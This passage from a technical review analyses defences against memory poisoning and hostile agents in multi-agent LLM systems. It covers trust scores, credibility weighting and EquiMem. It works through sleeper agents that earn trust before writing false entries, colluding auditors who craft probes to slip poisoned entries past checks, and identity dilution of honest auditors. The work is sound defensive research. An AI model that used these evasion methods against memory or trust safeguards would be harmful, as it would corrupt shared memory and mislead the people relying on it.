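Bhardwaj simulated groups of ten agents, each carrying out 200 operations, in three scenarios. In the first, all ten agents were honest. In the second, one agent wrote poisoned entries throughout. In the third, a sleeper agent behaved normally for 100 operations and then began adding content that contradicted the memory. The honest agents finished with trust scores of about 0.945, and the constant poisoner with 0.048. The sleeper's score fell 72%, from 0.902 to 0.249.

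These figures don't follow from the Beta formula if each operation counts as one result:

| Agent | Published final score | Score if each operation counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.945 | 0.995 |
| Constant poisoner | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| Sleeper | 0.249 | 0.502 |

The difference matters most for the sleeper, because a score of 0.502 would have let it keep writing. The test must have used other weights, which the paper doesn't list. The published scores for good behaviour fit a weight of about 0.07 to 0.08 for each good operation, and the drop in the sleeper's score then implies about 0.27 for each bad one. With those weights, the sleeper would have fallen below the 0.3 threshold at around its 77th bad entry.

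No honest agent lost write access, which is encouraging. But the behaviour was synthetic, so the test mainly shows how the scores respond once the system has recognised an operation as good or bad. It gives little evidence of how often the system would recognise a false entry that seemed plausible.

### Sleeper attacks and fading evidence

Sleeper attacks are older than AI agents. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The sale fell through when the buyer became suspicious.

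A simple version of the Beta(2,1) model shows how much a good record can buy. Suppose that each operation counts as one result and that an agent completes 100 good operations, which raises its score to 102/103, or 0.99. It then writes only bad entries, and someone notices every one. After k bad entries its score is

102 / (103 + k),

which first falls below 0.3 when k is 238. The agent can therefore write more than twice as many bad entries as it did good ones before the system blocks it. An agent that misbehaves from the start loses the right to write after four.

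Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to let old evidence fade. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the existing counts of good and bad results by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. If the factor is 0.95, old evidence loses 5% of its weight with each operation, and the count of good results never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however long the run. At that factor, the same sleeper loses the right to write after 28 bad entries.

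Fading also makes it easier for an attacker to recover, because the system forgets bad results as quickly as good ones. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021), which applies the Beta model to networks of physical devices, uses two forgetting factors, with the smaller one for evidence of good behaviour. Good evidence then fades faster than bad. The table compares the three approaches, keeping the Beta(2,1) starting values fixed:

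| Fading per operation | Bad entries before the sleeper is below 0.3 | Good operations it then needs to reach 0.9 | Highest score for a flawless agent | Average score with one noticed mistake in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 238 | 2,049 | Almost 1 | 0.95 |
| All evidence by 5% | 28 | 48 | 0.957 | 0.91 |
| Good by 5%, bad by 1% | 22 | 261 | 0.957 | 0.78 |

The last two columns show some of the ways fading hurts honest agents, which can't reach as high a score and lose more of it with each mistake. With 5% fading, one noticed mistake lowers a flawless agent's score by 0.043, however long it has worked. Without fading, the same mistake after 1,000 good operations would lower it by 0.001. A long record also gives less protection against false accusations. Twenty-eight wrongful complaints in a row would block any agent under 5% fading, whereas an agent with 1,000 good operations and no fading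 could receive more than 2,300 without being blocked.

Uneven fading slows an attacker's recovery, but it is harsher on honest agents that sometimes make mistakes. This may be a good trade for a company that can easily replace a blocked agent, but it is a worse one if the agent is the only specialist in its field.

Weighting feedback by what is at stake, as the influence limiter does, would also stop a sleeper sooner. Jøsang and Ismail suggest doing this for valuable transactions. If a note about code formatting counts as 0.01 of a result and a note about which package to install counts as 1, the sleeper's score after 100 good formatting notes is 0.75 instead of 0.99. Without fading, it then loses the right to write after seven bad package notes instead of 238, though the first of the seven could still do serious damage.

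### Bad entries that nobody notices

All these calculations assume that people or checks catch every bad entry. If they catch only one in ten and the rest produce no feedback, the sleeper can write 2,380 bad entries before it loses the right to write, even if evidence never fades. With 5% fading, it may never lose that right. If exactly every tenth bad entry is caught and evidence fades after every operation, the sleeper's score levels off at no lower than 0.36, because the evidence from each detection keeps fading until the next one arrives. If evidence faded only when new feedback arrived, the sleeper would lose the right to write after 280 bad entries.

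The problem is worse if the system counts unnoticed bad entries as good, as SuperLocalMemory's signal for consistent writes might. An agent that writes only bad entries, half of which go unnoticed, would then have a long-run score of about 0.5. Without fading, its score would fall below 0.3 only if the system noticed more than 70% of its bad entries.

A later audit suggests that useful feedback can be missing altogether. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined the databases from their own use of the program, which held Beta trust scores for 37 sources of evidence, based on 629 observations. All 37 scores were exactly 0.5 because every observation had recorded a neutral result of 0.5. A score that stays at 0.5 would never trigger a block at 0.3.

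The software had been recording a neutral result whenever it had no evidence. Each neutral result adds half a good result and half a bad one, so the score stays the same but becomes harder to move. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that one good result raises a new score by 0.167, but a score with 200 neutral results by only 0.0025. In Jøsang and Ismail's earlier model, a mixed result adds 0.5 to both the good and bad counts, while an absence of feedback adds nothing.

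The fault didn't show up in the program's ordinary records because the number of observations kept rising. Bhardwaj and colleagues found it by checking whether any score had changed from its starting value, a test that any operator of a reputation system could run. They have since fixed the cause they identified, but they don't claim that the scores now distinguish good sources from bad ones.

### Choosing the threshold

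A threshold of 0.3 is strict for newcomers and lenient for established agents. Under the simple Beta(2,1) model without fading, raising it to 0.5 would stop the sleeper after 102 bad entries instead of 238, but would stop a newcomer after two early mistakes instead of four. A threshold of 0.7 would stop the sleeper after 43 bad entries, but every newcomer would start below it and need some way to earn trust without writing.

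With no fading, an agent's long-run score is its share of good results, so an agent whose entries prove bad 69% of the time could stay above the 0.3 threshold and keep writing indefinitely. The threshold is therefore suited to removing agents that are nearly always wrong, but it can't ensure that the remaining ones are reliable.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a score threshold for memory entries instead of agents. The agent in the study answered questions about hospital patients, using a memory shared among the staff. The attacker asked ordinary-looking questions that contained false instructions, such as a claim that one patient's records had moved to another patient's number. A language model helped score each proposed entry from 0 to 1 by judging whether its code was safe and relevant, and the system stored only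 entries with high scores.

In a run with GPT-4o-mini, the system considered 23 entries and rejected them all, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed free of poison but empty. The highest score was 0.4. In a run with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system stored 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Every stored entry had a perfect score of 1.0, so a second check at retrieval with a threshold of 0.5 would have let all of them through.

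Sunil and colleagues conclude that designers need to calibrate such thresholds carefully, since a strict one can reject useful entries and a loose one can admit poison. But their results are weak evidence about the threshold, because the two runs used different models and the paper reports no comparison of thresholds with the same model. In the Gemini run, no entry scored between 0.4 and 1.0, so any threshold in that range would have admitted the same 54 poisoned entries. The attacker's justifications had led the scoring model to give those entries the same score as 28 harmless ones, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

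### Entries from before an agent lost its standing

Blocking an agent stops it from writing, but its earlier entries remain. SuperLocalMemory stores the agent's score at the time of writing, so a sleeper's earliest bad entries have the highest scores. In the simple model without fading, the first bad entry has a score of 0.99, and 101 of the 238 have scores above 0.5. If the system used these stored scores as weights, the entries would keep their influence after their author was blocked.

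Looking up the author's current score at retrieval would fix this, but it would also reduce the weight of the 100 good entries that the sleeper wrote first. A compromise is to quarantine everything from the first bad entry onwards and leave earlier entries in use until someone has rechecked them. This works only if investigators can identify the first bad entry, which is difficult if the early ones went unnoticed.

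A later version of the program was meant to weaken such entries gradually. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, describes a rule under which memories with low trust fade faster:

rate of forgetting = normal rate × (1 + 2 × (1 − trust)).

Memories with a trust of zero were meant to fade three times as fast as fully trusted ones. In the version 4.0 audit, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that this rule had never taken effect. Before looking up trust, the software checked whether the table of facts had an author column. It didn't, so the software treated every fact as fully trusted. Another table did record authors, but it covered only 69.8% of the facts, and 106 of its 4,340 rows named an author in readable form. The researchers hadn't yet connected the two tables when they published the audit.

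Marking an entry as invalid may not help either, according to *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), which tested five agent memory systems. The researchers gave each system an old policy that allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside vendors, and a new policy that prohibited it. An agent then queried the memory with an ordinary question and chose what to do. The researchers used nine such scenarios and nine language models, with ten trials for each combination.

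Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its filter for expired entries switched off both returned the old policy even though they had marked it as revoked, and ranked it above its replacement in every scenario. The agents took the harmful action in 43.1% of trials. Telling them to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because they received the text of both policies without the mark showing which was out of date. When the system removed revoked entries before the agents saw them, the agents never took the harmful action in 1,620 trials.

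That is strong evidence for checking an entry's status each time an agent retrieves it. But the study concerned outdated policies, not entries from discredited agents. An outdated policy usually has a newer replacement, whereas a sleeper's false note may be the only one on its subject, or may be newer than the true note it contradicts. Shen and colleagues also built a guard that withholds the older of two conflicting entries. Against a sleeper, this could hide the true entry and keep the false one.

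Removing the original entry also leaves behind whatever other agents concluded from it. In another test on Graphiti, an agent that had followed a revoked policy saved its decision in memory as a new entry. The filter then removed the policy but not the decision, which was still marked as current. When the researchers wrote the decisions directly into the store, agents took the harmful action in 71.6% of runs on the next task and 83.1% by the third, despite the filter. The rates were much lower, 7.5% and 12.8%, when Graphiti's own software selected what to save, because it kept only 22 of 358 decisions as active entries.

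A second agent wasn't much help as a check. When one agent had chosen the harmful action, a reviewer that searched the same unfiltered memory with a differently worded question made the same choice in 96.3% of runs. If that reviewer's verdicts fed into the trust scores, they would raise the score of the agent that wrote the bad entry.

SuperLocalMemory's list of changes shows who edited an entry, but not which entries an agent read before writing a new one. To find the conclusions that honest agents drew from a sleeper's notes, the system would also have to record the sources of each new entry, as MemClaw does.

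## Credibility scoring: weighting agents by their past answers

SuperLocalMemory's scores stayed at 0.5 because they received no useful feedback. Questions with known answers can provide that feedback, so they are a good way to test how much a learned track record can help. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes a system in which a team of agents answers each question, and the system weights their answers by credibility scores earned on earlier questions. The agents have no shared store of notes.

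### How a round works

Each agent drafts an answer, exchanges messages with other agents, and submits a final answer that may differ from its draft. The system can then turn each final answer into a vector, average the vectors weighted by credibility score, and choose the answer closest to that average. Alternatively, it can give the answers and scores to another language model, the coordinator, which writes the team's answer.

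Another language model, the judge, gives the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1. The system then divides the credit or blame according to each agent's contribution, which is its share of the influence on the team's answer. Contributions sum to 1, and an agent that talks the others into a mistake has a large one. The update rule is

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward).

The learning rate η sets how fast scores change. Ebrahimi and colleagues used 0.1, so if contributions lie between 0 and 1, a single question changes a score by at most 10%.

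When agents don't communicate, the system can calculate their contributions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. An agent's Shapley value is the change in the team's reward when that agent joins, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

For example, suppose two honest agents and a hostile one vote with equal weights. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a tie or no answer. If the hostile agent joins first, the reward falls from 0 to −1. If it joins second, the reward falls from 1 to 0, and if it joins last, the reward stays at 1. Its Shapley value is therefore −2/3. Each honest agent gets 5/6, and the three values add up to the team's reward of 1.

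To make contributions sum to 1, the system has to divide the Shapley values by the team's reward. The published formula omits this step. Without it, when the team is wrong, a hostile agent's negative Shapley value would multiply a negative reward and raise the agent's score.

Computing Shapley values is impractical when agents talk to one another. An agent's answer depends on which others it has heard from, so each team would need its own discussion, and five agents can form 31 teams. The system instead has the judge read the discussion and estimate each agent's contribution. It hides these estimates from the agents so that they can't tailor their behaviour to them.

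### Two rounds with one honest and one hostile agent

Suppose both agents start at 0.5. In the first round the team answers correctly, mostly thanks to the honest agent. In the second, the hostile agent talks the honest one into a mistake.

| Round | Honest agent | Hostile agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1: right answer, contributions 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 × 1.08 = 0.540 | 0.5 × 1.02 = 0.510 |
| 2: wrong answer, contributions 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.540 × 0.97 = 0.524 | 0.510 × 0.93 = 0.474 |

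The hostile agent's score rose in the first round because its team was right, and the honest agent's score fell in the second because its team was wrong. Their scores differ only because the judge gave them different shares of the credit. If the judge had always divided the credit equally, their scores would have stayed equal however many questions they answered.

The software seems to use a slightly different rule. In two examples that Ebrahimi and colleagues print in full, a team of five gave a wrong answer. Agents with a contribution of 0.2 kept almost the same score, while agents who contributed less gained credibility and those who contributed more lost it. This fits a rule that first subtracts an equal share, here 1/5, from each contribution. Subtracting this share hardly affects how agents compare with one another, but it stops the whole team's scores from rising or falling together.

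Under either rule, scores separate slowly. Suppose three hostile agents always agree on a wrong answer, two honest agents give the right one, and the system adds up the scores behind each answer. If every agent starts at 0.5, the hostile side leads by 1.5 to 1. Even if the judge divides all the blame equally among the hostile agents, the published rule lowers each of their scores by only 3.3% per question, so the honest side takes the lead only after 12 wrong answers.

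### Tests with a hostile majority

The main test used two honest agents and three hostile ones, which were told to make plausible mistakes without revealing their role. All five ran the same small model. For each question, the system drew six random links between pairs of agents, and linked agents exchanged answers. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and for the mathematics problems it compared the team's answer with a reference solution.

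The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct when the coordinator saw credibility scores. The figures in brackets are the gains, in percentage points, over a coordinator that didn't see the scores.

| Task | Llama 3.2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 47.5 (+8) | 12.0 (+6) | 75.5 (+10.5) |
| MATH (harder mathematics problems) | 40.0 (+7) | 11.5 (+5.5) | 65.0 (gain not given) |
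| MMLU (multiple-choice mathematics and statistics) | 35.5 (+15) | 21.0 (+9) | 43.0 (+25.5) |
| Open-ended research questions | 52.0 (+51) | 86.0 (+14) | 59.0 (+17) |

The scores also helped in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task when the agents formed a chain with the most credible agent first. The results are encouraging, but the 51-point gain is hard to trust because it implies that the Llama team got only 1% of the research questions right without scores, while the same team got 64% right without scores when arranged in a chain. Research questions have no single correct answer, so the judge that updated the scores also decided which answers counted as correct.

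A test without communication isolates the effect of the weights better. The system chose the answer closest to the weighted average, with either learned or equal weights. With Llama agents, learned weights raised the share of fully correct answers by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 5.75 on MATH and 2 on MMLU. The gains may have been larger with a coordinator because it could ignore a low-scoring agent instead of just giving it less weight.

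Ebrahimi and colleagues also varied the number of hostile agents on the MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed within about two points of 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile, while simpler methods such as majority voting never passed 24%. But MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The steady 31% may partly reflect how few questions the honest agents could answer, since four capable honest agents should have done much better with only one hostile agent in the group.

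### Majority voting and bad judgments

On GSM8K, majority voting did better than credibility scoring. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which had more trouble identifying each agent's contribution in long calculations. Another likely reason is that the attackers didn't coordinate. Each had instructions to make its own mistake, and three separate mistakes will often give three different numbers, so two honest agents who agree can win the vote. If the attackers had agreed on one wrong number, they would have won three votes to two, and learned scores would have been more useful.

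The experiments didn't include such collusion or a sleeper attack. A sleeper would build up the same score as an honest agent with similar contributions. But each update is a percentage of the current score, so unlike in the Beta model without fading, a longer good record wouldn't slow the sleeper's fall.

One printed example shows how the judge can misplace blame. The correct answer was B, but the team answered C. One agent answered C at every step, yet the judge gave it only an equal share of the blame, and it kept the team's highest score. Another agent answered B for the first half of the discussion, but the judge gave it twice that share, and its score fell. That agent may have misled others in its messages, but its answers don't suggest it was mainly responsible for the mistake.

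Ebrahimi and colleagues report that Qwen2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell by 54%, from 75.5%, when the much smaller Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as judge. That leaves about 35% if the fall is relative, or about 22% if it is in percentage points. The weaker judge sometimes returned only two contributions for a team of five.

Even GPT-4o mini did poorly on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems. In a sample of 50 problems, a single honest agent solved 32% before any discussion and 16% afterwards. The team with credibility scores solved 16% when the agents formed a chain and 12% with random links. The judge had a reference solution and tests, but it often gave full reward to code that didn't work. Running the tests would probably have given a more reliable reward than asking a language model to assess the code.

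### Why the judge shouldn't simply do the task

A stronger judge would make fewer of these mistakes, but Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it might then be more effective to have the judge do the task itself. Their experiments don't show whether this is true, because they didn't test GPT-4o mini answering the questions alone. On the mathematics problems, the judge was even given the solution.

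A team with a strong judge makes more sense if the judge checks only some of the questions and the system uses the learned scores on the rest. Checking one question in ten would reduce the judge's work by about 90%. It would also slow learning, so the three agreeing attackers in the earlier example would keep their lead for about 120 questions instead of 12. A team also makes more sense when answers are easier to check than to produce, or when the agents have files and tools that the judge lacks.

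A later system separates learning from use in this way. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, had agents debate training questions with known answers and store the debates, then kept the store fixed during testing. For each new question, an agent retrieves similar past situations and estimates how reliable each colleague is:

confidence = sum of similarities where the colleague was right ÷ sum of all similarities.

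Similarity here means how closely the colleague's current answer matches its answer in each stored debate. If the similarities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and the colleague was right in the first two debates, confidence is 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. The system labels answers with scores above 0.55 as high confidence and those with scores below 0.45 as low confidence.

The main tests used three agents, none of them hostile. Adding only the labels to ordinary debate raised average accuracy from 57.1% to 57.6% with Qwen2.5 and from 77.1% to 78.2% with Qwen3, and made no difference with Gemma 3. When agents could also read the retrieved debates, the labels added one to about two points. Such small gains are unsurprising if all the agents run the same model, because their records will be similar.

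The labels mattered more when most agents started with a wrong answer. On engineering questions with Qwen2.5, they reduced the rate at which correct agents switched to a wrong answer from 41.0% to 25.5%. On economics questions, the rate rose slightly, from 14.8% to 15.7%. Jin and colleagues warn that a store built from mistaken debates could reinforce a wrong consensus.

### What the weighted majority algorithm guarantees

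Experiments with a few small models can't show how a scoring rule would perform against every possible attacker. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) proved a guarantee for a simpler rule that applies to yes-or-no questions. *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) presents a version in which every agent starts with a weight of 1 and the system gives the answer with more total weight behind it. Once the correct answer is known, the system halves the weight of every agent that was wrong.

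The proof compares the total weight with the best agent's weight. Each time the system makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong answer, so halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. With n agents, the total after M mistakes is therefore at most n × (3/4)^M. If the best agent has made m mistakes, its weight is (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. Solving for M gives

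M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n).

If the best agent makes three mistakes, a team of five makes at most about 13. Adding a thousand hostile agents raises the limit only to about 31, however many questions the team answers. The limit is lower if several agents make few mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth show that if k agents each make at most m mistakes, n/k replaces n in the formula.

Weighted majority also reacts faster than credibility scoring. With three hostile agents against two honest ones, one wrong answer from each hostile agent cuts their combined weight from 3 to 1.5, below the honest agents' 2. Weighted majority grades each agent on its own answer, so nobody has to estimate contributions. But an honest agent loses half its weight for one mistake, and an agent can mislead others during the discussion and then submit the right answer without penalty.

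The guarantee assumes that all agents are present from the start. If an attacker can keep adding agents with a weight of 1, each new one outweighs any honest agent that has made a mistake. The system could give newcomers less weight. With five established agents at 1 and a thousand newcomers at 0.001 each, the limit is about 13.5 instead of 31. But if the best agent is one of the newcomers, the limit rises to about 37. The influence limiter has a similar trade-off.

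The system also needs to learn the true answers. Suppose a judge supplies them and gets e of them wrong. The best agent may then appear to make e extra mistakes, and the system may make up to e further mistakes that the judge doesn't recognise. The limit becomes

M ≤ 2.41 × (m + e + log₂ n) + e.

For five agents with m = 3, ten errors by the judge raise the limit from about 13 to 47. If an attacker can fool the judge repeatedly, as in the earlier example of a package that passes its tests but steals passwords, the limit keeps growing.

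Finally, at least one agent has to be reliably good. If the best of five agents is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, the system is guaranteed to make at most about 247 mistakes. If the best agent is wrong on more than about 41% of the questions, the limit exceeds the number of questions and guarantees nothing. Charikar also describes a version that picks an agent at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and reduces a wrong agent's weight by only a quarter. If the best agent makes 100 mistakes, this version's expected number of mistakes is at most about 122.

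Two studies examined what a hostile agent can achieve if it knows the correct answers and the scoring rule. Both used one honest and one hostile agent, and measured error as the share of the weight behind the wrong answer. In *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020) found that if the hostile agent must plan all its answers in advance, always lying is close to the best strategy. The hostile agent soon loses its influence, and the system's long-run error rate equals the honest agent's.

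An attacker that adapts can do better. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses a strategy in which the hostile agent lies until its weight falls, then tells the truth until the honest agent makes a mistake and the weight recovers. If the honest agent is right 90% of the time and each mistake halves an agent's weight, this raises the system's long-run error rate from 10% to 11.5%. No strategy can raise it above 19%. The paper also shows that an adaptive version of the algorithm resists such attacks better and performs as well as possible in the long run.

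## EquiMem: weighting entries without assuming any agent is honest

Credibility scoring needs a judge that can tell which agents were right. An alternative is to check whether an entry is consistent with what the memory already contains. This requires neither known answers nor a record of the contributor's past. A-MemGuard runs this check when an agent retrieves entries, while EquiMem runs it before admitting an entry to a memory shared by debating agents.

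### A-MemGuard: finding the odd one out

A-MemGuard usually compares four retrieved memories. A language model works out separately what each one implies for the current task, and a judge model writes a consensus plan and removes any memory that conflicts with it. The system stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson", which the agent consults before it acts. For example, a rule to put urgent-looking emails first seems harmless until a phishing email arrives. Reasoning based on that rule then favours the phishing email, unlike reasoning based on the other memories.

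*A-MemGuard*'s headline reduction of more than 95% describes only part of its results. With an agent that handled hospital records, the paper reports that attack success at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but the attacker still got the final result it wanted in 6% to 36% of cases, depending on the language model and retrieval system. In one setup, retrieving eight memories instead of two lowered this rate from 42% to 4%, probably because the additional legitimate entries could outweigh the poisoned one. That advantage disappears if planted entries form the majority, as in the FARMA attack.

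The researchers also tried replacing the judge model with a calculation that flagged reasoning whose vector was far from the average. The attack then succeeded in at least 72% of cases at every threshold they tried. EquiMem also uses calculations instead of a judge, but it measures both the distances between vectors and how an entry changes search results.

### How EquiMem scores an entry

Meng, Narvekar and colleagues (2026), in *EQUIMEM*, argue that agents shouldn't vote on entries. Checking an entry takes effort, and a single vote rarely changes the outcome, so an agent may approve everything without looking. A colluding majority can also admit false entries or block true ones. In EquiMem, one agent proposes an entry and the others audit it without voting. The system uses the searches they are already making as probes.

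The first check looks for entries that could turn up in answer to an unusually wide range of questions. The system counts how many stored vectors lie close to the new one and compares this with the running average:

detection score = 1 − (neighbours of the new entry ÷ average number of neighbours).

An entry with two neighbours gets a score of 0.6 when the average is five. As written, the formula gives zero to an entry with an average number of neighbours and a negative score to one with more. But in one of the paper's examples, an entry with 1.42 times the average number of neighbours gets 0.31, so the software may scale the score differently.

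The second check measures how much the entry reorders what other agents retrieve. The system picks one pending search at random from each auditor and compares the results with and without the new entry. The distance between the two lists is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, and changes near the top count most. Then

alignment score = 1 − average of (auditor's credibility × distance).

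With the paper's settings and five results per search, a new entry that ranks first produces a distance of about 0.50, and one that ranks fifth produces a distance of 0.03. If five auditors have full credibility, and the entry ranks first in one auditor's results and leaves the other four lists unchanged, the alignment score is 1 − 0.50/5 = 0.90.

EquiMem combines the two scores by taking their geometric mean, here √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73. A good result on one check then compensates less for a bad result on the other than it would in an ordinary average. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, combine to 0.3 rather than 0.5.

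The system admits an entry if its combined score is at least the median score of recently admitted entries. The threshold starts at 0.5, and the system provisionally accepts everything until it has 30 scores. After that, only scores at or above the current median count toward later medians, so the threshold tends to rise and can hardly fall. If proposal scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first 30 would have a median of about 0.5, but after 30 more admissions the median would be about 0.75 or higher. Using the median of all proposals would stop this drift, but the system would then reject about half of them however good they were.

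In one of the paper's examples, an agent proposes a note stating that Tobe Hooper directed *E.T.* An auditor's search for the film's director had returned a note naming Steven Spielberg, and the new note displaces it. The combined score is 0.24, below the threshold of 0.52, so the system rejects the new note. A model that reviewed the note by itself accepted it because it was fluent and named a real director.

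### Applying the weight at retrieval

EquiMem uses each admitted entry's combined score as its weight. In a vector memory, it multiplies the length of the entry's vector by the square root of this weight, which is meant to make low-weight entries harder to retrieve. Whether this works depends on how the system compares vectors.

Suppose a note recommending package A has a similarity of 0.80 to a query and a weight of 0.81, while a note recommending the malicious package B has a similarity of 0.85 and a weight of 0.64. The query and the original vectors all have length 1.

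| Comparison method | Package A | Package B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.68 | A |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.85 | B |
| Straight-line distance (lower is better) | 0.61 | 0.53 | B |

Cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction, so changing the vector's length doesn't affect it. With straight-line distance, shortening a vector can even bring it closer to the query. The paper's appendix names the search index and the model that produces the vectors, but not the comparison method. Meng and colleagues didn't test EquiMem without the retrieval weights, so it isn't clear how much the weights contribute.

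Even with an inner product, the effect is modest, since an entry admitted with a weight of 0.5 keeps 71% of its similarity. A system that uses cosine similarity could avoid the problem by multiplying each result's similarity by its weight after the search.

### Memories stored as graphs

EquiMem also works with memories that store facts as links between items, such as "mug, located in, cabinet". The first check then tests whether a new link fits the other links around an item and whether existing paths between the two items support it. The second tests whether a randomly chosen new link connects to the path each auditor is following. New links stay hidden until they pass. At retrieval, the system multiplies the weights along a path, so one weak link lowers the weight of the whole path.

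In one example, an agent in a simulated household records that a mug is hot and in the cabinet before heating or moving it. The system gives the new links a combined score of 0.10 and rejects them. With a filter that removes only improbable-looking text, the other agents read the links, conclude that the task is finished, and fail it.

### What the credibility weight rewards

An auditor's credibility depends on whether its probes are well formed. A probe must not be empty, must have valid syntax, and must come from the context that the auditor has declared. If δ is the rate of adjustment, the update rules are:

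- after an invalid probe, new credibility = (1 − δ) × old credibility
- after a valid probe, new credibility = (1 − δ) × old credibility + δ

An auditor whose probes are invalid a fraction p of the time receives the extra δ only in the remaining 1 − p of rounds. On average, therefore,

new credibility = (1 − δ) × old credibility + (1 − p) × δ.

The two sides balance when credibility equals 1 − p, so an auditor with 20% invalid probes should settle at an average of 0.8.

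This proof treats δ as constant, but EquiMem sets it to the share of probes that were invalid in the current round. If every probe is valid, δ is zero and no auditor's credibility recovers. If only one of five auditors ever makes mistakes, it loses a fifth of its credibility with each mistake and never regains it. If all five make mistakes independently at the same rate p, credibility settles at 0.8 × (1 − p) instead of 1 − p.

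A more serious problem is that a hostile auditor can submit valid probes. In the collusion attack that Meng and colleagues tested, each hostile auditor searched for the text of the stored entry farthest from the poisoned one. The poisoned entry barely affected the results, so it seemed harmless. They say that these fabricated probes fail the validity check, but an attacker could make the same searches as part of its normal activity in the debate. Choosing at random from the auditor's pending searches wouldn't help if they were all of this kind.

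In a vector memory, lowering a colluder's credibility wouldn't help either. Suppose that three honest auditors each find a distance of 0.50 and two colluders each find a distance of 0. The alignment score is

1 − (3 × 0.50)/5 = 0.70,

whether the colluders' credibility is 1 or 0, because their probes contribute nothing to the sum. With five honest auditors, it would be 0.50. Dividing by the auditors' total credibility instead of their number would largely fix this. If each colluder's credibility had fallen to 0.1, the score would be 1 − 1.5/3.2 = 0.53. Under the published formula, an attacker could also add more identities to dilute the honest auditors' evidence. Twenty colluders would raise the alignment score to 0.93.

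Credibility works better against collusion in the graph version, where a colluder's support for a link counts for less as the colluder's credibility falls. But an auditor in this version also loses credibility when a new link doesn't connect to its path, so an honest auditor could lose credibility because a false link had nothing to do with its work.

### Tests with and without hostile agents

Meng and colleagues tested EquiMem with six agents, all running the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. They used two vector memories (Voyager and MemoryBank), two graph memories (AriGraph and G-Memory), and three frameworks for organising the debate. The four benchmarks covered questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), long conversations (LoCoMo), simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop).

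Without hostile agents, EquiMem scored highest in all 48 combinations. The table gives the results for MemoryBank with one framework, MacNet. Scores are percentages, but each benchmark uses its own measure.

| System | HotpotQA | LoCoMo | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.6 | 19.8 | 47.3 | 23.5 |
| Memory without a safeguard | 33.6 | 20.7 | 48.9 | 24.2 |
| A-MemGuard | 44.5 | 32.7 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
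| EquiMem without credibility weights | 52.1 | 34.5 | 62.2 | 49.4 |
| EquiMem | 56.1 | 38.8 | 66.0 | 55.0 |

These large gains suggest that comparing entries with the rest of the memory catches many ordinary model mistakes. The alignment check was especially important for answering questions. Without it, the LoCoMo score in this setup fell to 20.7, the same as with no safeguard. EquiMem's lead was less consistent with another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. The filter for improbable text narrowly beat EquiMem on two of the four benchmarks when the agents used G-Memory.

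EquiMem also adds little running time because it makes no extra calls to a language model. On HotpotQA with MemoryBank, it increased running time by 3.3%, compared with 94% for A-MemGuard.

The researchers then made one, two or three of the six agents hostile. EquiMem's scores stayed within 2% to 5% of normal with one hostile agent and within 9% to 16% with three. With three hostile agents, the scores of two simpler safeguards, the text filter and a language model that reviewed each entry separately, fell by 19% to 35%, often to below the scores of agents with no memory. The attack tests didn't include A-MemGuard.

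Meng and colleagues conclude that credibility weights matter little in normal use, where removing them lowered scores by roughly 2 to 6 points, but are decisive under attack. They removed the weights only in tests without attackers, so the claim about attacks has little direct support. They also say that a single hostile auditor's credibility falls below 0.1 within a few rounds. Under the published rule, an auditor that starts at 1 and sends only invalid probes would take 11 rounds to fall that far if the other four sent valid ones. In the vector memories, EquiMem's resilience more likely came from the honest agents' searches than from the weights.

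The poisoning attack was also fairly easy for EquiMem to resist. In vector memories, the attacker placed its entry near the centre of all the stored vectors, where the detection check is most likely to notice it. In graph memories, according to the attack's description, the new link will fail the check on existing paths. The attacker did adapt its text to get past the two simpler safeguards. A harder test would use a false entry on an obscure subject, worded to target one later question. Average benchmark scores might hardly change even if such an attack worked every time.

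### New subjects and corrections

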